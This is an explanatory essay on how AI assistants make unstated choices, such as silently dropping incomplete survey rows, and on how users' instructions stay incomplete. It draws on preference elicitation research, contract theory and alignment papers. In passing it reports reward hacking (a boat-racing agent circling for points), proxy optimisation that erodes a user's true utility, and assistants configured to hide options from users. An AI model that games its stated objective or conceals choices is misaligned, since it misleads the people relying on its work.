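# When users cannot list their preferences in advance: how AI assistants can surface the choices they make

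## Instructions and the choices they leave open

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests written in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. People give an assistant a request for the task at hand and, often, a list of preferences for all future tasks. These lists stay incomplete because people can only write instructions about behavior they have noticed or imagined. The assistant decides everything else itself, and the user may never learn what it decided. To make those choices visible, designers can have the assistant ask before it acts, show the user alternatives, or report its decisions with the finished work. They can also have a second reviewer check what it did.

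We use one invented example throughout. A user gives an assistant 1,000 customer survey responses and asks it to clean the data and report mean satisfaction by region, on a scale of 0 to 10. The North has 400 responses. Of these, 300 are complete and average 8.0, while the other 100 lack only the customer's age and average 4.0. The South has 600 complete responses averaging 7.5. If the assistant drops incomplete rows, the North's mean is 8.0, higher than the South's. If it keeps them, the North's mean is (300 × 8.0 + 100 × 4.0) / 400 = 7.0, lower than the South's. The user gave no rule about missing ages because they hadn't considered that ages might be missing.

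Dropping the incomplete rows would be ordinary practice, which statisticians call listwise deletion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *When Listwise Deletion Works*, looked for it in 158 articles from two leading political science journals. In 80 articles, the researchers stated or implied that they had deleted incomplete cases, and in 42 they reported filling in missing values. Software defaults may account for some of this deletion, since the common regression functions in R, a statistics language, drop incomplete rows unless the analyst changes a setting.

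Whether deletion is right depends on why the values are missing. If the age question was on the last page of the survey and unhappy customers quit before reaching it, deletion would remove those customers from the data. But if a faulty web form saved 100 test entries, keeping them would be a mistake. The spreadsheet would look the same in both cases. Lin and Liu make a related point about regressions that estimate causal effects. They show that deletion can be right or wrong for the same observed data, depending on which variables influence which, even when the values go missing in the same way.

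### Discretionary choices, underspecified requests and defaults

How the assistant treats those 100 rows is a discretionary choice, meaning a decision that the user's instructions do not settle and that could reasonably have gone another way. Reporting medians would be an error rather than a discretionary choice, because the user asked for means.

Discretion is a long-standing idea in law, where judges apply general rules to cases that no legislator foresaw. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) apply it to the training of language models. They focus on the annotators, human or automated, who judge which of two model outputs is better and have wide latitude when the principles they apply conflict or give no answer. Buyl and colleagues argue that unless someone examines this latitude, nobody can know what standards a model is learning. On a smaller scale,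 a user who receives only a finished table similarly cannot tell what standards the assistant used to make it.

An underspecified request leaves out something the user cares about, so that several results would satisfy its wording. For example, both 8.0 and 7.0 answer the request for the North's mean after cleaning. Every request leaves details open, but it is underspecified only if the user cares how some of them turn out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification in prompts in nearly the same way. Their example is a travel adviser whose developer specified its tone and forbade it to make bookings but wrote nothing about visas or bad weather.

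A default is what the assistant does when no instruction applies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's published rules for its models, describes defaults as the model's "best guess" where nobody has specified a preference. Most of them give way to a user's instruction. OpenAI has defaults so that people can predict what the model will do without writing an instruction for everything. This works well for tone or length, which a user can see in any answer, but much less well for deleted rows, because a user has to know about a default before they can override it.

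### System prompts, rules files and agents

The user's request is seldom the only instruction an assistant receives. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to assume that the user may not be able to see the system prompt. A survey company could put "remove incomplete records" in its system prompt without the user in the example knowing.

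Users can also save their own instructions in a rules file, a plain-text file that an assistant loads at the start of every session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes CLAUDE.md, the rules file for the company's coding tool. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes AGENTS.md, its counterpart for other coding tools. A standing rule is an instruction saved for all future sessions, either in a rules file or in an assistant's memory. Standing rules enter the model's working text alongside the conversation. Anthropic warns that Claude treats them as context and that nothing enforces them.

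A standing instruction about one thing can also change how an assistant handles another. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this on 20 scenarios in which the user had a decision to make. When the model's memory held only neutral facts about the user, at most 3% of its answers told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. When the memory included a preference for short answers, the share ranged from 3% to 38%. A user who asks for short answers has not asked the assistant to decide for them, and may not realize that a preference saved weeks earlier affected the advice.

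An agent is an assistant that can run programs, edit files or browse the web, and that uses each result to choose its next step. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave their agents a Python session, a command line and a file editor, with up to 250 messages or an hour for each analysis. The agents decided for themselves how to clean the data and handle missing values, and no person stepped in before the final report.

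Long tasks of this kind require more discretionary choices, many of which appear only midway. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of an agent that browses the web, found that many of the agent's assumptions arose at points that neither the user nor the agent could have predicted while planning. Similarly, the assistant discovers the missing ages only after it opens the file, when the user has already written the request.

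### Four cases

Sometimes the user has a preference but forgets to state it. Suppose the user's team has a written convention that every customer with a score counts, and the user meant to paste it into the request.

Sometimes the user has a preference but thinks it too obvious to mention. A user who asks for a mean by region, for example, may assume that a missing age makes no difference because the calculation doesn't use age. Askell and colleagues call such expectations "background desiderata", standards that a user might not bring up even when asked to spell out their goals. Their example is a programmer who expects the assistant to stay in the programming language of the existing code. An unstated preference is one the user already holds but has not expressed, whether they forgot it or took it for granted.

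In other cases, the user has no view about missing ages until they see 8.0 and 7.0 side by side and realize they want every customer counted. This is a triggered preference, one that a person forms on seeing an option, fact or result that brings it to mind. It often starts from unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, rather than being unsure whether it will occur. A user who is unsure whether any ages are missing can write "if any are, keep the rows", but only because they already have the possibility in mind.

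Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) used SIDECAR, a tool that lists the decisions an agent has made. One of them said it turned up "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". Remarks like this show that users overlook some decisions, but not how often.

Finally, unnoticed behavior is something the assistant does that the user would object to but has not yet seen or recognized. The user receives two numbers, 8.0 for the North and 7.5 for the South, and forwards them to a manager. Neither number shows that 100 customers were deleted. A column of counts reading 300 and 600 would at least give a careful reader a chance to notice. *Fail Loudly* (2026) uses the term silent errors for wrong but plausible results that a data-analysis agent delivers with no sign of failure, and its audit found them even in an agent that repeatedly verified its own work.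 Unnoticed behavior can overlap with the other cases, since the deletion may go against a preference that the user forgot to mention or thought obvious. It needs separate treatment because any remedy that depends on the user complaining will fail.

### What each remedy can reach

Elicitation is any method of drawing out what a person wants, including questions, examples and comparisons. A clarifying question is one the assistant asks the user to settle a choice before acting on it. A decision report is an account of the assistant's discretionary choices, given with the finished work. These tools cover different cases from a longer list of instructions.

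| The user... | Longer list | Clarifying question | Displayed options | Decision report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgot to state a preference | Yes, if something jogs their memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, but after the work |
| thought it too obvious to state | Rarely | Yes, if the question is specific | Yes | Yes, but after the work |
| has no preference until shown alternatives | No | Only if the question lays out the alternatives | Yes | Yes, if it gives the alternative and its effect |
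| would object but never sees what happened | Only if a rule happens to cover it | Only if the assistant spots the choice beforehand | Only if the assistant spots the choice beforehand | Yes, if the report includes the choice and the user reads it |

Lists do worst because they include only what the user can already think of. Yang and colleagues name three kinds of requirement that developers tend to miss when they revise a prompt by trial and error. The first applies only under a certain condition, such as a visa reminder for foreign travel. The second concerns rare but serious failures, such as recommending a dangerous activity. The third is hard to check by looking at the output, such as a requirement that the suggested sights be close together. A rule about missing ages is both conditional and hard to check.

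How useful a question is depends a lot on its wording. A user who has not thought about missing ages will have no answer to "Do you have any preferences about cleaning?" but will probably answer "A hundred Northern responses lack an age; should I keep them?" If the assistant adds that the North's mean is 7.0 with those responses and 8.0 without them, the question becomes a display of options.

However, showing the effect of each option might lead a regional manager in the North to simply pick the 8.0. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a viewer for comparing many analyses of the same data, and they left out how each option would change an analysis's result so that people would judge options on their merits. In the survey example, leaving this out would hide the fact that makes the choice worth raising. An assistant could avoid both problems by asking why the ages are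 missing before giving the two means.

A decision report comes after the assistant has made its choices, when some of their effects may be hard to reverse. Recalculating a mean is easy, but a user cannot withdraw figures that a manager has already acted on. A stated assumption is a middle option between asking a question and reporting afterward. The assistant names its choice and continues without waiting for an answer. All three methods depend on the assistant recognizing that it has made a choice. When it does not, the user needs a reviewer, either a person or a second model, to check the work for unreported choices.

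### Most choices are harmless

The assistant in the example makes many other choices, such as how many decimals to print and which region to list first. It might also fill in the missing ages with estimates instead of leaving them blank, which would not affect a mean that does not use age. Whether deleting the incomplete rows matters depends on what they contain. If the incomplete Northern responses average *x*, the North's mean with everyone included is 6.0 + *x*/4. If *x* is above 6.0, the North leads with or without those rows. If *x* is below 6.0, dropping the rows changes which region leads. The user cannot know *x* when writing the request, but the assistant can quickly calculate both means.

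Some evidence suggests that competent analysts diverge on relatively few choices. Balaji and colleagues collected 223 analyses, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams, of whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. They extracted 317 distinct decision points from the code, but only 17 both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and met their test for real disagreement. Those 17 predicted whether an analysis would support the hypothesis nearly as well as a wider set of 36 did (a cross-validated R² of 0.26 against 0.29, where 1 would be perfect prediction). One of the decisions associated with the conclusion was how to handle records that lacked a skin-tone rating, the same problem as in the survey.

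The researchers themselves say the figure of 317 is probably too high. Neither set of decisions explains most of the variation in verdicts. Disagreement is an imperfect guide to importance, because a choice that few analysts make can still change the result. The findings also come from a single question in data analysis, so the proportions may differ in programming or writing.

Bertran and colleagues found both patterns in their experiments. On a question about television news and political views, their agents' estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that passed an automated audit. But a short specification can be enough if it settles the choices that affect the conclusion. When the researchers gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study, the estimates clustered around that team's result, and the choices still open did not change the conclusion.

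Asking the user about every choice would not solve the problem. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* liked getting questions while the agent worked, but the researchers expected that a question about every decision would overburden people, and they called for thresholds. People also differ in which choices matter to them. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a designer with no coding background saw several real gaps in her request concerning an algorithm but considered them irrelevant to her. An assistant should raise the few choices that would matter to the particular user and make the rest itself. In the survey example, it should round the averages without comment and tell the user about the 100 missing ages.

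## How much of what they want people can write down

Users can only tell an assistant the preferences they think of, and people can miss many of their own, even for choices they care about. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students what mattered to them in choosing a degree program or a summer internship. The students left out about half of the objectives they later marked as relevant.

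All three studies used much the same method. Students first listed every objective that mattered to them, such as location or pay. They then read the researchers' master list of about 30 objectives and ticked those that applied to them. Finally, they matched the entries on their own list to the items they had ticked. Any ticked item without a match counted as an objective they had missed.

| Decision | Students | Items ticked | On their own list | Missed |
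|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA program, already chosen (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 (56%) |
| MBA program, already chosen (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 (54%) |
| Summer internship, not yet chosen | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 (53%) |

The paper's abstract gives the share missed as nearly half, although these averages are slightly higher. Students in the internship study missed about as much as the others, even though they had a week to think, got a reminder partway through and could consult other people.

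Many of the missed objectives were important. In the first study, 71% of students had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had missed the top one. In the second study, the figures were 79% and 35%. Students in the internship study rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of themselves.

Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software, a company assembled from about a dozen acquired firms. Starting in 1995, Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14, or 36%. The group agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the students' ticks,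 because an executive could accept the whole list while caring little about parts of it.

### Does a checklist inflate the count?

Ticking an item is easier than thinking of it, and people may tick whatever sounds sensible. If so, the figures overstate how much the students had forgotten.

Bond and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous, so students had little reason to look thorough, and that people would be unlikely to give high ratings to objectives they had ticked for show. In the second study, students ranked their top ten objectives a week after choosing them, when they were less likely to remember which ones had been their own. In the internship study, the researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the final rating task, and it scored only 2.9 out of 9. They also think that students matched their own entries to the master list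 too generously, which would make the students' lists look more complete than they were.

These replies address the concern that students were showing off better than the concern that the objectives they read influenced their answers. The mentoring item appeared only at the rating stage, so the study could not show how many students would have ticked it on the master list. A student might also sincerely come to value an objective only after reading it. The studies therefore cannot separate preferences students already had but did not state from those prompted by reading an objective, although someone writing instructions would leave out both kinds.

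The students were choosing schools and jobs, not instructing an assistant, and the researchers had no direct evidence that incomplete lists led to worse decisions. "About half" is a reasonable warning that a first draft may be incomplete, but it doesn't measure how complete a typical rules file is.

### Narrow thinking and shallow thinking

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) studied why people miss so much. They had 94 students list what they wanted in a poster for their room, then tick items on a master list and explain their omissions. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about 49% described thinking too narrowly, for example by fixing on a few aspects of the choice. Another 36% described not giving it enough thought.

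The 2008 data also showed signs of narrow thinking. The researchers sorted each master list into four categories and found that students had often thought of several objectives in one category and hardly any in another. In the first study, students averaged 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, where an even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36. Part of this gap comes from picking each person's best category afterward, which would show some unevenness even in random lists.

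The researchers then tested several ways to help people list more objectives. Category names helped when people also got a second try at the list. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic, then added an average of 4.5 more after going through headings such as "personal objectives after graduating."

Headings did less when students had them from the start. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, those with headings listed more objectives than those without (an average of 12.7 against 9.2), and their lists were more specific, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 items that they later ticked. Sample objectives did not help either. Students who began with four examples missed an average of 10.8 items, perhaps because the examples kept them thinking along the same lines.

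The largest experiment, with 295 students, compared ways of asking for a second attempt at a list of internship objectives. Students who were simply asked to review the list and add anything missing added an average of 0.55 objectives, and four in five added nothing. Students who were first warned that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt added 2.77. Those given both the warning and category names added 3.56, which was not reliably better than the warning alone. Those given the warning and a target of at least nine more objectives added 4.87. Across the experiment, students rated the additions as highly as their original entries.

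"Is anything missing?" is therefore a poor question for users to ask themselves or for an assistant to ask them. People do much better once they believe something is missing, but even then, the students later found many more relevant objectives on the master list.

### A procedure for drafting instructions

Bond and colleagues recommend that people list their own objectives first, then challenge themselves to double the list, and consult outside material last. The same order should suit someone writing instructions for an assistant, although the experiments did not test that use. In the survey example, it might go like this:

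1. Write a list without looking at examples. The user asks the assistant to remove duplicate responses, report means to one decimal place and put the regions in a table.
2. Assume that half is missing, and try to double the list. The user adds that the assistant should correct misspelled region names, leave out responses from employees and state the survey dates.
3. Go through categories, such as the data, the changes to it, the finished result and the people who will use it. Under "changes," the user writes that the assistant must not alter anyone's score.
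4. Ask why each item matters. The user wants employees left out because the figures should represent customers. It follows that every customer who gave a score should count.
5. Compare the list with colleagues' lists and any existing checklist. A colleague who ran last year's survey may remember that many people skipped the age question.

Asking why is especially useful here. The user still has not thought of missing ages, but from "count every customer who gave a score" the assistant can infer that it should keep those 100 customers, and that it should drop the rows if they turn out to be test entries from a faulty form. Colleagues also help, because people who know the same work think of different parts of it, as the Seagate interviews illustrate.

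### Preferences that form when someone asks

This procedure works best for preferences the user already has. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments suggesting that people often form a preference while answering a question, especially when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar.

In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, participants chose between two bets. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher.

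Economists who doubted the result repeated the experiment with tighter controls and stronger incentives, but the reversals persisted. Later experiments eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that few people face when they write instructions.

Similar reversals occur outside gambling. When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. In the survey example, a user writing a general rule about data quality might ask for complete records only, but might keep everyone if asked whether to ignore 100 customers.

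Researchers disagree about how far people construct their preferences when they choose, rather than already having them. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that construction often matters but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs. According to *The Synthesis of Preference Bridging Behavioral Decision Research and Marketing Science*, a commentary on that paper, Simonson also holds that inherent preferences are common and that some are dormant. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that the idea of an inherent preference is unclear, and that preferences can be both constructed and stable.

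For someone writing instructions, the practical difference is that the wording of a question may change a constructed preference but should have little effect on a dormant one. If a user gives conflicting answers to two fair versions of a question, neither answer is ready to become a standing rule.

### Criteria that change as people read outputs

People also revise what they want when they see results. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners develop automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organizations from tweets. The participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading.

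Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. The researchers called this "criteria drift". They suspected that more time would not have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced.

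The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, and its nine volunteers are too few to show how common drift is. The problem persists, though. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for steering automated scoring, notes that several existing tools still require users to specify their criteria in advance.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested drift more directly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024, presented at a 2026 conference). Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users wrote criteria for a model's answers, first from the prompt alone and then after seeing three outputs. Participants added or refined about as many criteria after seeing the outputs as they had written beforehand. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether the advice was understandable, but they averaged 4.2 afterward. One dietitian ruled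 out the paleo diet only after an output recommended it.

Everyone in the study saw outputs, so the study cannot show how many of these criteria people would have thought of simply by trying a second time. The outputs also seem to have influenced what people asked for. For example, experts began asking for bulleted lists after reading answers that used them. This is another reason for users to write their own list before looking at a draft.

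Assistants can also suggest criteria, with mixed results. Eight of the nine practitioners in the study by Shankar and colleagues were pleased that the tool's suggestions reflected what they wanted. But Szymanski and colleagues found that criteria from models such as GPT-4o mostly restated the prompt, while dietitians added specifics such as limits on sugar. Newer models may do better. Users who accept a list of suggestions still have to consider what it leaves out.

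Some later evidence points to more stable criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, followed a team that consulted teaching experts about a chatbot. The experts made no major structural changes to their criteria after using the chatbot, perhaps because they had already worked on them in earlier sessions.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of scores agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the relative weight the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable. People who seem to have a new preference may sometimes be applying an old one inconsistently.

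A list of instructions therefore needs a trial before the user relies on it. One of the practitioners in the 2024 study thought everyone should look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. In the survey, the user could ask the assistant to mark 20 random responses as kept or dropped before it calculates any means. Since 100 of the 1,000 responses lack an age, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10 responses had the problem, the chance would be about 18%, and the user would probably finish the trial without learning that a rule was missing.

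## Why a list of instructions cannot cover every case

With more trials and more colleagues, the user could make a longer list, but not a complete one. Economists and legal scholars reached the same conclusion about contracts decades ago. A contract, like a list of instructions, sets out what someone should do before anyone knows what will happen. A complete contract would cover every possible circumstance, and real contracts fall far short of that.

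*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. The paper lists reasons people leave such gaps, and most of them also apply to the survey request.

| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In the survey request |
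|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | No term for a hurricane | No rule about missing ages |
| Covering it would take too much effort | The parties skip unlikely events | The user does not go through every column that might have blanks |
| Nobody can describe or check it clearly | A court could not establish the facts | "Drop careless responses" has no agreed test |
| The parties expect to settle it later | They plan to renegotiate | The user plans to look at a draft |

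Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write about reward functions, the scoring rules that designers use to train some AI systems. In one case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such gaps between the reward and what designers want "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and argue that designers should plan for them.

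Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill in the gaps. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

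Adding a rule against breaking things would not solve the problem. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase. But if the patients consider the vase sacred, they may care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore expect that AI systems will need a way to consult the norms of the people around them, since no designer could write them all down. Unlike the box-moving robot, assistants built on language models can now often guess unstated requirements.

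### How much thinking is worth the effort

Some gaps are sensible, because finding them would take more effort than fixing the problem later. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) models this choice. A buyer and a seller can sign a contract for a known design, A. With probability ρ, A is wrong for the buyer, and another design, A′, which neither party has thought of yet, would be right.

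Before signing, the buyer can look for problems. If A is wrong, the buyer finds A′ with probability *b*. The search costs T(*b*), which rises ever more steeply and grows without limit as *b* approaches 1. If the buyer misses the problem, changing the design later costs an extra *a*.

Tirole describes the parties to a contract as "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". They know that something might go wrong, but they cannot say what. His example is a rise in the price of oil. Anyone could foresee one, but the people drafting a contract may still not think to link the contract's price to the price of oil.

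For the two parties together, it is best to stop thinking when a little more thought would cost as much as it is likely to save, which is when T′(*b*) = ρ*a*. Since certainty is infinitely expensive, they should always stop with some chance that they have missed a problem.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a user's request omits something important, and that redoing the work would take 60 minutes. Then ρ*a* is 12 minutes. If thinking takes T(*b*) = 6 × [−ln(1 − *b*) − *b*] minutes, the best *b* is 12/(12 + 6), or two thirds. The user should think for about 2.6 minutes and accept a 6.7% chance of an undetected omission. If redoing the work took only 10 minutes, the best *b* would fall to 25%, and the user should accept a 15% chance. Users should therefore think longer about instructions for work that is hard to undo, such as figures that a manager will act on.

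Buyers in Tirole's model may think more than this, because a seller can charge extra for a late change. If the buyer loses value Δ with the wrong design, and the seller gets a share σ of any gain from renegotiating, the seller can extract *h* = σ(Δ − *a*). The buyer's actual effort satisfies T′(*b*) = ρ*a* + ρ[*h* − ρ̂σΔ], where ρ̂ is the chance that A is still wrong after a search that found nothing. The last term reflects a discount that the seller offers at the start because both sides expect the later charge.

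When a late change to a contract costs nothing to make, the buyer ideally would not think ahead at all, but buyers still do so to avoid what the seller would charge for the change. Tirole calls such contracts too complete. An assistant does not usually bargain over corrections, so a user has less reason to overthink a request.

The model also shows that, under the same condition that makes the buyer think too much, a seller who discovers A′ gains by hiding it. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) similarly finds that, under some conditions, an employee who knows of more options than their employer benefits most from leaving the employer unaware of some. An assistant has no profits of its own, but a company that profits from one option could configure its assistant not to mention another.

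### Planning for events that nobody can describe

Economists disagree about how much it matters that people cannot foresee events. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that under certain conditions it does not matter. In their view, people ultimately care about how well off an event leaves them. If people can forecast those payoffs, they can base a contract on them and fill in the physical details once they know what has happened.

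Such a contract works only if people report their payoffs honestly, because a court cannot observe those payoffs. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, describes a way to get honest reports. Suppose the price rises with the value the buyer reports, and a buyer who values the product at 10 reports only 6. The seller can challenge this report, in which case the buyer pays a fine and must choose between buying at 8 and not buying. A buyer whose true value was 6 would refuse, but this buyer accepts and so exposes the lie. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine twice as large for a false challenge. The seller therefore challenges only false reports, and the buyer does best by telling the truth.

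Maskin and Tirole prove that contracts of this kind can achieve as much as contracts that describe every event, provided that:

- the parties can attach probabilities to their possible payoffs;
- both of them learn afterward what happened;
- the ideal contract would treat two situations alike if they differ only in ways that do not affect anyone's preferences;
- the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If they cannot, a version of the result still holds when they dislike risk, because the contract can then use a random fine.

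They do not expect anyone to use these contracts. They wanted to show that unforeseen events alone do not explain why real contracts are incomplete, at least in the models economists were using. Maskin later conceded that it "may well be too much to expect" people to forecast their payoffs. Even good forecasts may not be enough. *Unforeseen Contingencies* uses a different kind of model, in which two parties sharing a risk can compute their expected payoffs, but the right way to share it depends on so many fine details that no description they could write comes close to capturing it.

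### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, found a deeper problem with modeling people who have not thought of a possibility. One of their examples comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who was planning a house and did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. Someone in that position does not know that the regulations forbid it, and also does not know that they lack this knowledge, because the question has not occurred to them.

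Economists usually model knowledge with a list of possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which some ages are missing. A person knows an event if it happens in every state they consider possible. Dekel and colleagues added three assumptions about unawareness:

- If people are unaware of an event, they do not know that it has happened, and they do not know that they do not know.
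- People never know that they are unaware of a particular event, although they may know that they are unaware of something.
- If people are unaware of an event, they are also unaware of being unaware of it.

To see the contradiction, suppose a user is unaware that ages might be missing, and let F be the fact that they are unaware of this. By the third assumption, the user is also unaware of F. By the first, they do not know that they do not know F. But by the second, "the user does not know F" is true in every possible state. Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, so the user must know that they do not know F, which contradicts the earlier step.

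Let U(E) be the states in which a person is unaware of event E, K(E) the states in which they know it, and Ω the set of all states. Then U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. If economists drop the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, but still assume that people who know one thing also know what follows from it, then anyone who is unaware of a single event knows nothing.

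Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the list of states, which has to serve as both the economist's description of the world and the person's own. If someone has not thought of missing ages, their own description should not include that possibility. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a more general model that allows for unawareness among several people.

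Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, dispute the conclusion. They argue that the three assumptions need to hold only in states that represent real situations, not in those that merely describe what a person considers possible. With that change, they build a standard model in which someone is unaware of an event.

Not thinking of something is different from lacking the concepts to think about it. Most users can understand missing ages but have not thought of them, so a brief mention is enough. Someone without a programming background may need an explanation before they can form a view about a technical choice.

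### Which premise fits the user?

The review *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) distinguishes an unforeseen event from one that a person has considered and ruled out. Telling someone that an event "might or might not happen" can change their decision if they had not considered it, but gives them no information if they had. For example, telling the survey user that "some ages may be missing" could lead them to write a new rule, even if they aren't told whether any are.

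A user writing a request is therefore closer to the person Dekel and colleagues describe than to Maskin and Tirole's forecasters. The user cannot assign a payoff to deleting 100 customers if they have never thought of it.

Users might still have a useful forecast of how the whole job will turn out. Dekel and colleagues compare this to choosing a route to work. A driver who knows how long each route usually takes can choose one without listing every cause of delay. Similarly, someone who has had to correct three of an assistant's last 20 reports can decide how carefully to check the next one without knowing what might be wrong with it.

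However, that kind of experience depends on learning how things turned out, as a driver always learns how long the journey took. Maskin and Tirole also assume that both parties learn afterward what happened. The survey user who receives 8.0 and 7.5 doesn't learn this, and may count the report as a success. When users don't notice what the assistant did, this assumption fails even more clearly than the one about forecasting.

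An instruction about results can still cover events the user has not imagined. "Tell me about any cleaning step that changes which region comes first" would cover missing ages, duplicate responses and misspelled region names. It would work only if the assistant compared the results with and without each step. It would also miss changes that matter for other reasons, such as deleting the comments of the unhappiest customers.

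Users can also keep their options open. Dekel and colleagues describe the economist David Kreps's proposal that people show they expect surprises by how much flexibility they want to keep. A user who cannot guess what the assistant will remove can ask it to save every removed row in a separate file. The user doesn't have to name the reason for removal, but still has to open the file or hear about its contents.

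### When an omission becomes costly

A gap in a list of instructions, like a gap in a contract, may do no harm. The danger is greater when someone works hard to satisfy what the list does include. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of teachers paid according to test scores, who may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better.

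*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this kind of pressure must eventually do harm. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The person gives an AI system a score to push as high as possible, and that score is based on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

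The main theorem depends on the set of achievable states in which the person's utility is at least *u*. Suppose this set is compact for every *u*, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Then, for any incomplete score and any level *u*, the system will eventually push the person's utility down to *u* or lower, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some *u*, the system can maximize at least one incomplete score without pushing utility that low.

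Suppose an assistant has three hours for a report. It spends *a* hours checking the figures, *b* hours on presentation and *c* hours recording changes to the data, so *a* + *b* + *c* = 3. The user's true utility is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra hour on a task helps less than the one before, and skipping any task entirely is disastrous. But the instructions mention only checking and presentation, so the stated score is ln *a* + ln *b*.

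| Checking (*a*) | Presentation (*b*) | Recording changes (*c*) | Stated score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 1.495 | 1.495 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −3.80 |

Each time the assistant takes more time from record-keeping, the stated score rises by less and the user's true utility falls by more. The score can never exceed 0.81, but the true utility can fall without limit.

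The example meets the theorem's conditions if the attributes are ln *a*, ln *b* and ln *c* rather than the hours. None of them can exceed ln 3. If their sum must also stay above a fixed level, none can fall too far, so the set of allowed values is compact. Without that requirement, ln *c* can fall as low as we like as *c* approaches zero.

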